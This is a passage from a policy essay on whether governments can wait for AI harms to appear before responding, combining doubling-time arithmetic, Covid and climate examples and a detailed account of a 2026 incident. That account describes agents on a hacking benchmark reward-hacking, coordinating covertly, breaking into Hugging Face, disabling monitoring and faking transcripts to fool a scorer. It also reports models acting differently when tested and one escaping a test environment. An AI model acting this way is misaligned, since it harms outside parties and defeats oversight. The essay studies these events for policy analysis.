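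The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, 64 months later. A problem that doubles every seven months doubles just over nine times in that period, so a law that takes that long must be proposed when the problem is about 1/565 of its critical size. If the critical level were 10,000 serious incidents a year, the law would have to be proposed when there were about 18 a year. An emergency order that takes effect in two weeks could wait until the problem had reached about 95 percent of its critical size.

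The 64-month figure is a little unfair to the EU because its drafters added the rules on general-purpose models late. Counting from the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, enforcement took 44 months, which raises the fraction to 1/78. Any legislature would still consider a problem of that size small. But because the response time is in the exponent, cutting it by less than a third makes the permissible starting size seven times larger.

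### METR's doubling time

The seven-month figure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. Its staff estimate how long a skilled person takes to do each of more than a hundred software tasks. They then fit a curve to each agent's results to find the task length at which it should succeed half the time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. This length is called the agent's "time horizon". It is a measure of task difficulty, and an agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person. In March 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

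Growth has been faster since 2023. METR's fit as of October 2026 gives a doubling time of about 129 days for that period (95 percent confidence interval: 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The table compares the two rates.

| Response | Time to take effect | Latest starting size if the problem doubles every 7 months | Latest starting size if it doubles every 129 days |
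|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 2 weeks | 95% of critical size | 93% |
| California's frontier-AI law, from the introduction of SB 1047 to SB 53 in force | 23 months | 1/10 | 1/43 |
| AI Act, from ChatGPT's release to enforcement | 44 months | 1/78 | 1/1,300 |
| AI Act, from proposal to enforcement | 64 months | 1/565 | 1/35,000 |

Companies can be slow too. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) write that most of the safety practices AI developers will need take over two years to prepare. They give no breakdown, but if preparation takes two years and the problem grows at the faster rate, companies would have to start when it is about 1/51 of its critical size.

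The last figure in the table is too rough to take literally. The confidence interval alone runs from about 1/5,000 to 1/435,000, and task length is a poor proxy for harm. METR's tasks are self-contained, can be scored by computer, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels.

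Measurements are also least reliable on the longest tasks. METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, a notice it added in May 2026 with its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate because the agent had earned its score in a way the designers did not intend.

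Even with a perfect measure of task length, we would not know how harm depends on it. If harm grew only with the square root of task length, it would double every 258 days, and the AI Act's fraction would be about 1/190 instead of 1/35,000. If it grew with the square, the fraction would be less than one in a billion. Some harms may not grow smoothly. An agent that can complete nine-tenths of a cyberattack may do no damage, while a slightly better one may do a great deal. METR's estimate is good evidence that an important capability is growing exponentially and quickly, but it cannot establish *T* for any particular harm.

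### A week in March 2020

An epidemic is a better test of the formula, because each infection causes others and early growth is close to exponential. On 16 March 2020 the UK government advised people to isolate if ill and to keep their distance from others, and on 23 March it imposed a mandatory lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* (2025) says the lockdown should have come a week earlier. The Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, said the evidence suggested that this would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July, by 48 percent, or about 23,000.

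The figure comes from a model by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, which compared the actual lockdown with one a week earlier, on 16 March. If a week's delay nearly doubles the deaths, the epidemic was effectively doubling about every seven and a half days. Recorded cases in the United States were then doubling every three days, and at that rate a week's delay would have multiplied deaths by five. The British figure is lower, perhaps partly because many people changed their behaviour between 16 March and the actual lockdown. Ferguson told the statistics regulator that the model allowed for this.

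Critics objected to the number and to how confidently the Inquiry presented it. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused it of treating speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The regulator also raised the matter. Replying for the Inquiry in February 2026, Ben Connah accepted that the Inquiry had not sufficiently expressed the model's uncertainty (*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*). He maintained that the overall finding still stood, because the consensus of the evidence was that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives.

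UnHerd (2025) went further and called the 48 percent "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3 percent on average. That average covers lockdowns in many places, imposed at different stages of the epidemic, so it is weak evidence about one week in England. But so large a gap between the two percentages is a good reason to treat the 23,000 as one model's estimate, not a count.

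In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, the statisticians Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) raise doubts about how much the lockdown itself reduced infections. Deaths, intensive-care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April, earlier than policymakers expected. People who die of Covid usually die some weeks after infection, so infections may have started falling before the lockdown became law. In that case the advice of 16 March, or people's own caution, did much to slow the virus, and the lockdown deserves less credit than the Inquiry gave it. The case for early action would still largely hold, because delaying whatever slowed the virus would have been harmful. The Inquiry itself thought that if the advisory restrictions had come sooner, the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary.

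The Inquiry also found that by 13 March the true number of cases was clearly several times higher than officials had estimated. If the real number is four times the estimate used in the formula, two doubling times have already passed.

### How people misjudge growth

Anyone who underestimates growth will think there is more time to wait than there is, and psychologists have found that most people do underestimate it. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes the best-known experiment, which William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran in 1975. Participants saw an index of air pollution for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some had to predict by intuition what the index would be five years later (the correct answer was 25,000). Others had to guess when it would reach 25,000 if nobody stopped it (the correct answer was five years). In some versions, 90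 percent of participants gave less than half the right figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Participants did no better when they saw a graph or made a separate estimate for each year.

The legal scholar Hanjo Hamann has since pointed out that the series was not truly exponential and that pollution need not grow exponentially, so participants who expected growth to slow were not necessarily miscalculating. Teichman and Zamir accept the criticism but note that many later studies, with different designs, found the same bias. In one, about a third of participants multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods, as if growth were linear. Prizes for accuracy made people spend longer on the task but did not improve their answers. Advanced students of economics and business made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

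In a 1978 paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and his colleague Han Timmers wrote that the 1975 participants had continued the series at a constant rate of growth but typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. An official who made that mistake would treat a seven-month doubling time as 35 months or more. A law that takes 64 months would then seem safe to start when the problem had reached 28 percent of its critical size, but it would need to be started at 1/565 of that size.

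*Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) found in an experiment that the bias was much smaller among people given doubling times than among those given growth rates. The earlier *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people also do considerably better with a shrinking series, although even then only about a quarter of those shown numbers got it right. Counting back from the critical size in halvings, as the formula does, is therefore probably easier than projecting forward from today.

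*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies that tested whether correcting these misperceptions changes people's views on policy. The participants were Americans, surveyed in the second half of March 2020. In the first study, they guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

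In the second study, half the participants first read a short warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase. Their estimates curved upward more, and they supported social distancing more than the others did. In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Those who had to make four intermediate estimates gave final figures 173 percent higher than the figures from those who answered at once. They were also more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

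Both effects on support were statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (*p* = 0.019 and 0.024). Participants also gave their opinions during a frightening epidemic, which Lammers and colleagues think may have made them readier to understand exponential growth than participants in earlier experiments. A warning about AI might have less effect, since most people have not seen its harms multiply in the same way.

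Waiting can also seem attractive when people misjudge how a problem accumulates, even if nothing grows exponentially. *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007) cites surveys in which most Americans thought climate change was a serious risk but also thought that large cuts in emissions could wait for more evidence of harm. Sterman and Booth Sweeney gave MIT graduate students problems about carbon in the atmosphere. Emissions at the time were about twice the rate at which natural processes removed greenhouse gases, so the amount in the air would keep rising until the two rates were equal. Most of the students believed the amount could stabilise while emissions stayed above removal, which is like expecting a bath to stop filling while the tap runs faster than the drain.

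People who make this mistake assume that a problem will stop soon after somebody acts on it. Harm from an accumulated stock continues for some time after that, and this time should be counted in *R*. AI has such stocks too, such as the copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Teichman and Zamir think the bias helps explain why governments responded late to both the pandemic and climate change, but it is probably only part of the explanation. British ministers had epidemiologists to do the arithmetic for them, and the Inquiry praised the quality and speed of the scientific advice while blaming poor data, indecision and a lack of urgency. Experts can also calculate correctly from the wrong doubling time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts a guess that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, a little above the long-run trend, but Claude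 Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February.

### If growth levels off, harm lags or the response is fast

Few things grow exponentially for ever. An epidemic, for example, slows as it runs out of people to infect. Suppose the problem follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve towards a ceiling *K*. If *K* is below the critical size *C*, no response is necessary. If it is above, the latest starting size is roughly *K*/(*K* − *C*) times what it would be under exponential growth. With a ceiling at twice the critical size, the AI Act's fraction rises from 1/565 to 1/283. With a ceiling only 10 percent above the critical size, it rises to about 1/52. Levelling off therefore makes a large difference only if it happens below the critical size or barely above it.

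The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so nobody can tell from it where growth will level off. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to its data, because small differences in the data imply very different ceilings. METR had also seen no evidence of a slowdown. Growth may still slow without stopping. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes part of the recent speed to a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. It predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that spending makes up a sizable share of the total. A return to the seven-month rate would move every response in the table from the last column to the one before it.

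A temporary plateau also helps if governments use it. A 12-month pause in growth during the AI Act's 64 months would raise the fraction from 1/565 to 1/172. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) doubts that governments would use the time. He expects a plateau to make politicians complacent and to discredit the people who had warned them. Computing power would keep getting cheaper during the plateau, so progress could be explosive once it resumed. In the formula's terms, the pause would add a year to the lead time, but officials might waste that year and then face a smaller *T*.

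The objection from slow deployment is stronger. If harm trails capability by *G* months, a government that watches capability can wait to start its response until capability reaches 2^(−(*R* − *G*)/*T*) of the critical level. With a three-year lag and a seven-month doubling time, the AI Act could start at 1/16 of the critical level instead of 1/565, and California's 23-month response could begin 13 months after capability passed the critical level. A lag of several years is quite believable for a harm such as mass unemployment.

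But this gain goes only to a government that acts on tests of capability. If it waits for harm, and the harm grows as fast as the capability did, the same growth happens three years later and the government has no extra time to respond. Slow deployment would help such a government only by making the harm grow more slowly. If harm doubled every two years, a response on the AI Act's timetable could begin when the harm was at 16 percent of critical size and still be fast enough. Leicht also gives a reason to expect shorter lags in future. Early chatbots did little damage because hardly anyone depended on them, whereas a new model can now reach people through products they already use.

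Governments can also act quickly when they have to, as the US government did with its export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026. Blunt measures like this have a small *R*. A delay of two weeks barely matters when a problem takes several months to double, which answers most of the argument that legislation is too slow.

A government that plans to act when a problem reaches 95 percent of its critical size must know the problem's current size to within about 5 percent. In March 2020, British officials misjudged the size of the epidemic several-fold. Deciding also takes time, even when the measure is familiar. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October 2020 that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" did not begin until 23 October. A blunt measure interrupts a problem but does not solve it. None of the UK's four governments had a strategy for leaving the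 first lockdown when they entered it.

Whether two weeks is short also depends on the doubling time, *T*. For an epidemic that doubles every three days, an order that takes two weeks has to start when the epidemic is at about 1/25 of the critical size. AI is growing far more slowly than that, but Clymer and colleagues consider it possible, while stressing that they are highly uncertain, that AI agents able to do AI research could improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year. If the relevant capability then doubled every month, the two-week order would have to start at 71 percent of the critical size, and a 23-month law at about one eight-millionth. Slower development, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has called for, would lengthen *T* rather than shorten the response time, *R*, and doubling *T* helps exactly as much as halving *R*.

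## Will AI problems be visible before they are large?

Calculations based on doubling times help a government only if it knows roughly how large a problem is. Premise 2 of the waiting view is that governments will know this, because AI problems will become noticeable while still small. For that to happen, a sign has to appear, somebody has to recognise what it means, and somebody with the power to respond has to act on it.

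All three steps have to happen in time. In the worked example, waiting was better than acting early only if the risk of acting too late stayed below about 9 percent. If the steps are independent and equally reliable, each has to succeed about 97 times in 100 to keep the risk that low. If early action also destroys benefits, the threshold rises to 21 percent, and each step still has to succeed about 92 times in 100.

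### Why small signs might come first

Hanson claims that lumpy progress averages out over a wide field, which is one reason to expect warning before AI problems become large. If AI systems improve a little at a time across thousands of tasks, a system that can do great damage should come after many that can do only slight damage, and the owners of those earlier systems will already have had trouble with them.

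The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a more specific version. Their continuity hypothesis is that dangerous AI behaviour will appear in weak and clumsy forms before it can do serious harm. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the events of that summer support this hypothesis. AI companies lost control of agents, and the public heard about it while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces".

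They also say they paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, as opposed to widespread use, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They say they underrated the "jaggedness" of AI, meaning that a system can be far better at some tasks than at others, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at cybersecurity.

Jaggedness is a problem for Hanson's argument too. Average ability across all mental tasks can rise smoothly while one ability rises sharply, and an attacker may need only that one. His averaging is a good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly surpass people at everything, but a much weaker reason to expect plenty of warning about an AI that breaks into computers. Outsiders also have more trouble noticing accidents during testing, because they can watch how people use a product but not what happens inside a company's laboratory.

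Even continuous progress may leave little time to respond, as Google DeepMind's researchers conceded. The forecasters behind the "AI 2027" scenario argue this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier work. They accept that progress will be continuous but expect it to become extremely fast once AI systems improve their own successors. They compare it to Mount Everest, which is continuous but a bad place to ski. If a problem doubled every month instead of every seven months, the nearly four years of warning in the earlier example would shrink to less than seven months.

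### The fire-alarm argument

People may also fail to react to visible signs. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors feigning indifference.

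Yudkowsky's explanation is that people look at each other to judge whether reacting would be embarrassing. A fire alarm removes the embarrassment, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He thinks nothing will do the same for AGI. Some experts will find each advance alarming while others explain why it is not real AGI. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he flew in 1903.

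The students in the experiment had adequate warning, so the argument is mainly about recognising warnings and acting on them. It is also about AGI in general, which has no agreed definition and may have no obvious starting date. A company losing control of a particular system is a much more definite event, and people can agree that it happened even if they disagree about what it means.

### When tests show too little

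An ability can appear suddenly in test results even when the skills behind it have improved smoothly. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake spoils it. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete about one attempt in 200. At 95 percent it completes one in 13, and at 99 percent three in five. Someone who only counts completed tasks will see almost nothing until late, but could see the change coming by measuring reliability at each step. Better measurement therefore solves part of the problem, but the number of attempts also matters. At 90 percent per-step reliability, a tester who tried the task ten times would probably conclude that the system could not do it, yet 1,200 separate attempts would produce about six successes.

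Better measurement helps less if models behave differently when they recognise a test, and Bengio and his co-writers report that models now do this more often. A clean result could then come from a safe model or from a dangerous one that behaves well under observation. Developers can look for the difference in a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it acts. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this text does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to lie in this reasoning.

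The problem may get worse as models improve. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two recent disclosures by OpenAI that California's attorney general has cited against it. In October the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The continuity hypothesis depends on bad behaviour staying visible as it becomes more dangerous, and these findings are evidence that it may become less visible.

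### Skewed evidence

Casper and colleagues complain that researchers study what is easy to measure. For example, researchers can easily count a language model's openly prejudiced statements and train it to stop making them, but trained models still show subtler prejudice in the words and ideas they associate with different groups. They also cite a study by Ren and others, which found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. A better score on such a test might mean only that the model had become more capable.

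Researchers also tend to look for the problems they know. Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender, but in India caste, religion and the country's 22 official languages matter too. In a sample of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, values related to performance far outnumbered those related to users' rights or ethics.

Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches, as an example of unprecedented harm. They count that record among the reasons engineers neglected warnings before the tenth launch. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because even if every launch had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would still have gone well 39 percent of the time.

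There were warning signs before the Challenger disaster, though. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the disaster, which describes how technical problems became acceptable because people repeatedly judged the risks manageable. Each decision to go ahead became a reason to accept the next problem. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It is a failure to recognise signs that have already occurred. Singh thinks something similar happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

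### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test of premise 2 so far, because outsiders could examine the agents' own records. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. That was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to the company's models.

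On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on those began looking for ways to cheat. In the process they discovered one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

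The agents had already worked out the answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This was reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend, and AI systems have done it for years in far less harmful ways. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. A few agents saw what the others were doing, called it unethical and refused to join in.

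The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the platform's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

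METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July. OpenAI's account and Axios's report show how much there was to notice before then.

| Date | Sign | What OpenAI did | Days before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file | Nothing known | 60 |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | An internal team notices such cases in late May, but the matter goes no further | 46 |
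| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which staff trace to agents using a message board | On-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop | 14 |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents knocks out an internal service | The security team repairs it, and the evaluations resume | 7 |

Employees saw several of the signs, but Singh explains that each team saw a different problem. A researcher reading a transcript would notice a model behaving oddly, security staff would notice suspicious use of credentials, and the people running the service would notice that it had failed. The leaders of the July repair did not know that the message board existed. The repair wiped it, and the agents built another within days.

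OpenAI had software that monitored its models' chains of thought, but was not running it on these evaluations. The company calculates that the software's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI and California disagree about how the company learned of the attack. OpenAI says that its own security alert on 19 July led it to the agents, and that it then notified Hugging Face. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company, by its own admission, learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. On either account, that was roughly a week after the attack. Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public on 16 July.

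### What followed

OpenAI acted fastest. It quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its next model, Astra. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune reports that new monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they have to pause the training or evaluation. In July the company took weeks to understand what its agents were doing, so a one-hour limit would be a large improvement if staff keep to it.

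The rest of the industry slowed down less. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the leading companies had all adopted the word "pacing" but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic maintained that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on the incident, Anthropic had also searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement and found three cases in which its models had escaped a test and hacked outsiders. The evidence was already in those records, but the company found it only after OpenAI's accident prompted it to look. Meta disclosed a case of its own on 6 August.

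Fifteen Republican attorneys general then wrote to OpenAI on 3 August and told it to preserve its data, and later that month Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Bonta sued in November, almost four months after OpenAI's announcement. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and writes that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Bonta wants civil penalties, court orders that would change how OpenAI works, and the surrender of any profits from the practices he describes. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

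The effect on Congress is harder to see. Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious safety incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that its sponsors took it from a broader bill, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that two of them had already published a draft AI law by early June. The intrusion therefore did not produce the bill, though it may have increased support for it. OpenAI endorsed mandatory audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

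That same month, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) called this a rare bipartisan moment. Two days later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

### Early notice, luck or negligence?

Kapoor and Narayanan see the intrusion as a warning that came while the harm was still small. The agents did little lasting damage and left a huge record of what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, society has learned about the danger without suffering much harm and can now invest in better ways to control agents.

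Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, is much less reassured. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls the attack "a major warning shot" and suspects that there may not be another as clear. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but she found a large organised effort. The investigators did not discover until the second-to-last day that agents had been working on ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked actions, all on a small scale. The faking was aimed at the automated scorer, but human investigators read the same transcripts. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden more from people if they had tried. She expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to run a covert operation inside an AI company.

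Cotra feels that the incident, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That fraction is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale for it, and the only goal that METR established was a better test score. Her point about the records is stronger, because the continuity hypothesis depends on agents being bad at hiding their traces, and these agents were already trying to hide theirs.

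Luck also played a part. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and the attack then wound down. METR does not know why the runs ended. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky the agents had hit another AI company rather than ordinary people. A small business might never have noticed the intrusion, or might have blamed human hackers.

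Other commentators see an ordinary security failure that people have presented as science fiction. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents and that journalists repeated the industry's claims about the agents' power. He points out that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. Casper told Scientific American that the test did not seem particularly well isolated or well monitored. According to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, the agents had also obtained credentials for accounts on four other services, and a Georgetown researcher said that in several of those cases somebody had left the front door open.

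Good evidence supports much of this. OpenAI later found that running its models with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the incident. But Higgins goes too far when he writes that the agents were coordinating as instructed, since METR and OpenAI both report that the agents were supposed to be isolated. The agents also exploited several previously unknown flaws, so they did more than use access that had been left open. Kapoor and Narayanan think that today's methods will not be enough for more capable agents without further investment.

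Negligence would still be evidence against premise 2. OpenAI had better information about its agents than any government could have, and it had strong commercial reasons to keep them out of other companies' computers, yet it took no effective action on signs that its own staff had seen six weeks before the attack. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent one.

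### Do warning shots lead to action?

A warning shot is an incident with limited harm that shows a larger danger is possible. OpenAI used the term for the July intrusion. Many people who want stricter or looser AI policy expect that such an event will eventually make their proposals popular. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, written before the intrusion, Leicht warns them not to count on it.

One of his reasons is that a useful warning may never come. As safeguards improve, they will stop careless and amateur misuse, so the first serious harm may be a large one caused by a determined group. Near misses rarely make national news. Job losses may appear as slightly fewer openings each year, with no single month bad enough to make headlines.

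People may also fail to connect a harm with AI. A cyberattack planned with an AI system looks much like any other, and by the time investigators learn that AI was involved, public attention has moved on. Leicht compares this to Covid, where serious discussion of a possible laboratory leak began only years after the virus had killed millions.

His other worry is that people will respond to the wrong thing. A deepfake that causes a market panic might dominate AI policy for years, even though it has little to do with the largest risks. By the time a more relevant incident occurs, politicians will have taken positions and passed laws, and the incident may change few minds. France similarly misdirected its response to German rearmament in the 1930s by strengthening the Maginot Line, which the German army went around in 1940.

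The July intrusion is partly a counterexample, because it did little damage and still led to national news, a pause in training and a lawsuit. Leicht's account fits the months before it much better. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several incidents that should have had a similar effect. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its model Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. The report made front pages but led to little more in Washington than one congressional hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of taxpayers and victims of domestic violence. Hardly anyone in AI policy reacted. In April Anthropic disclosed, deep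 inside a 244-page document, that its Mythos model had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to.

The attack on Mexico did far more harm than the July attack on Hugging Face but received far less attention. The essay argues that this was because the Hugging Face incident made a better story and the company responsible told everyone it was important. If so, public alarm is a poor measure of how large a problem has become, because it depends heavily on what companies choose to publicise, which is the selective disclosure that Casper and colleagues describe. A government that waits for public alarm could miss a serious problem and then respond to a smaller one.

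Attention can also go to the wrong remedy. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office states in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but the model was for internal use only. A law that applied only when a company releases a model would therefore not have covered it. Mandatory incident reporting, as in the FRONTIER Act, suits this case better. Depending on how Congress defines an incident, it could have brought many of the 80 losses of control to a regulator's attention without a subpoena.

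## How often have early warnings about technology been right?

The worked example used an invented figure, a 20 percent chance that an AI problem would be serious, and fairly small changes to that figure reversed the advice. One way to choose a better figure is to count how many earlier warnings about technology proved right. Several researchers have tried this, and their answers range from more than half to none.

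### Mazur's 31 alarms

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University made the most direct attempt to measure this in his 2004 book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 health alarms raised between 1948 and 1971 from Edward Lawless's 1977 catalogue of public controversies. They covered technologies as different as fluoridation, DDT, nuclear weapons testing and birth control pills. With 30 to 50 years of hindsight, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to a review of the same title in *Resources*. That is 58 percent, but even if the 31 cases were a random sample, there are so few that the true rate could easily lie anywhere between 41 and 74 percent.

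Mazur then looked for features that people could have used at the outset to judge which warnings to believe. The best guide was the source. Warnings that reached the press as reports of ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health threats. Neither the amount of coverage nor the effort journalists or their sources put into publicising a warning helped predict whether it was valid.

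These markers improve the odds but can badly misjudge a particular warning. An official who applied Mazur's markers mechanically would have ranked Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* among the least credible warnings, yet its attack on DDT was arguably the most important warning in the history of the environmental movement. It had neither of the good signs. Carson had some scientific training, but she wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers remembered two recent alarms, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

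### Eighty-eight alleged mistakes

A second group of researchers looked for regulation that turned out to be needless. They were responding to a common objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should not wait for proof before they act against a serious hazard. Critics say the principle leads to many false positives, meaning rules against dangers that are minor or do not exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 proposed examples in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner updated the work for the European Environment Agency in 2013, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They report that the agency's editors had asked industry for such examples before publishing their first volume on early warnings in 2001, and had received none that they thought suitable.

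The 88 cases came from interviews and from a search of the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares". A few books by critics of regulation supplied most of them. To count as a false positive, a case had to meet both parts of a definition:

1. The authorities suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it.
2. Later evidence gives at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk.

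The term "high confidence" comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which used it to mean 67 to 95 percent. To decide whether a case met this standard, the researchers turned first to reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then to national agencies, and then to journals. They usually did not call a case a false positive if expert bodies disagreed about it.

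Only four cases passed: the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, the warning labels on saccharin from 1977, US regulators' long reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn for fear of Southern corn leaf blight. The others fell into five categories.

| Category | Cases | What puts a case there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
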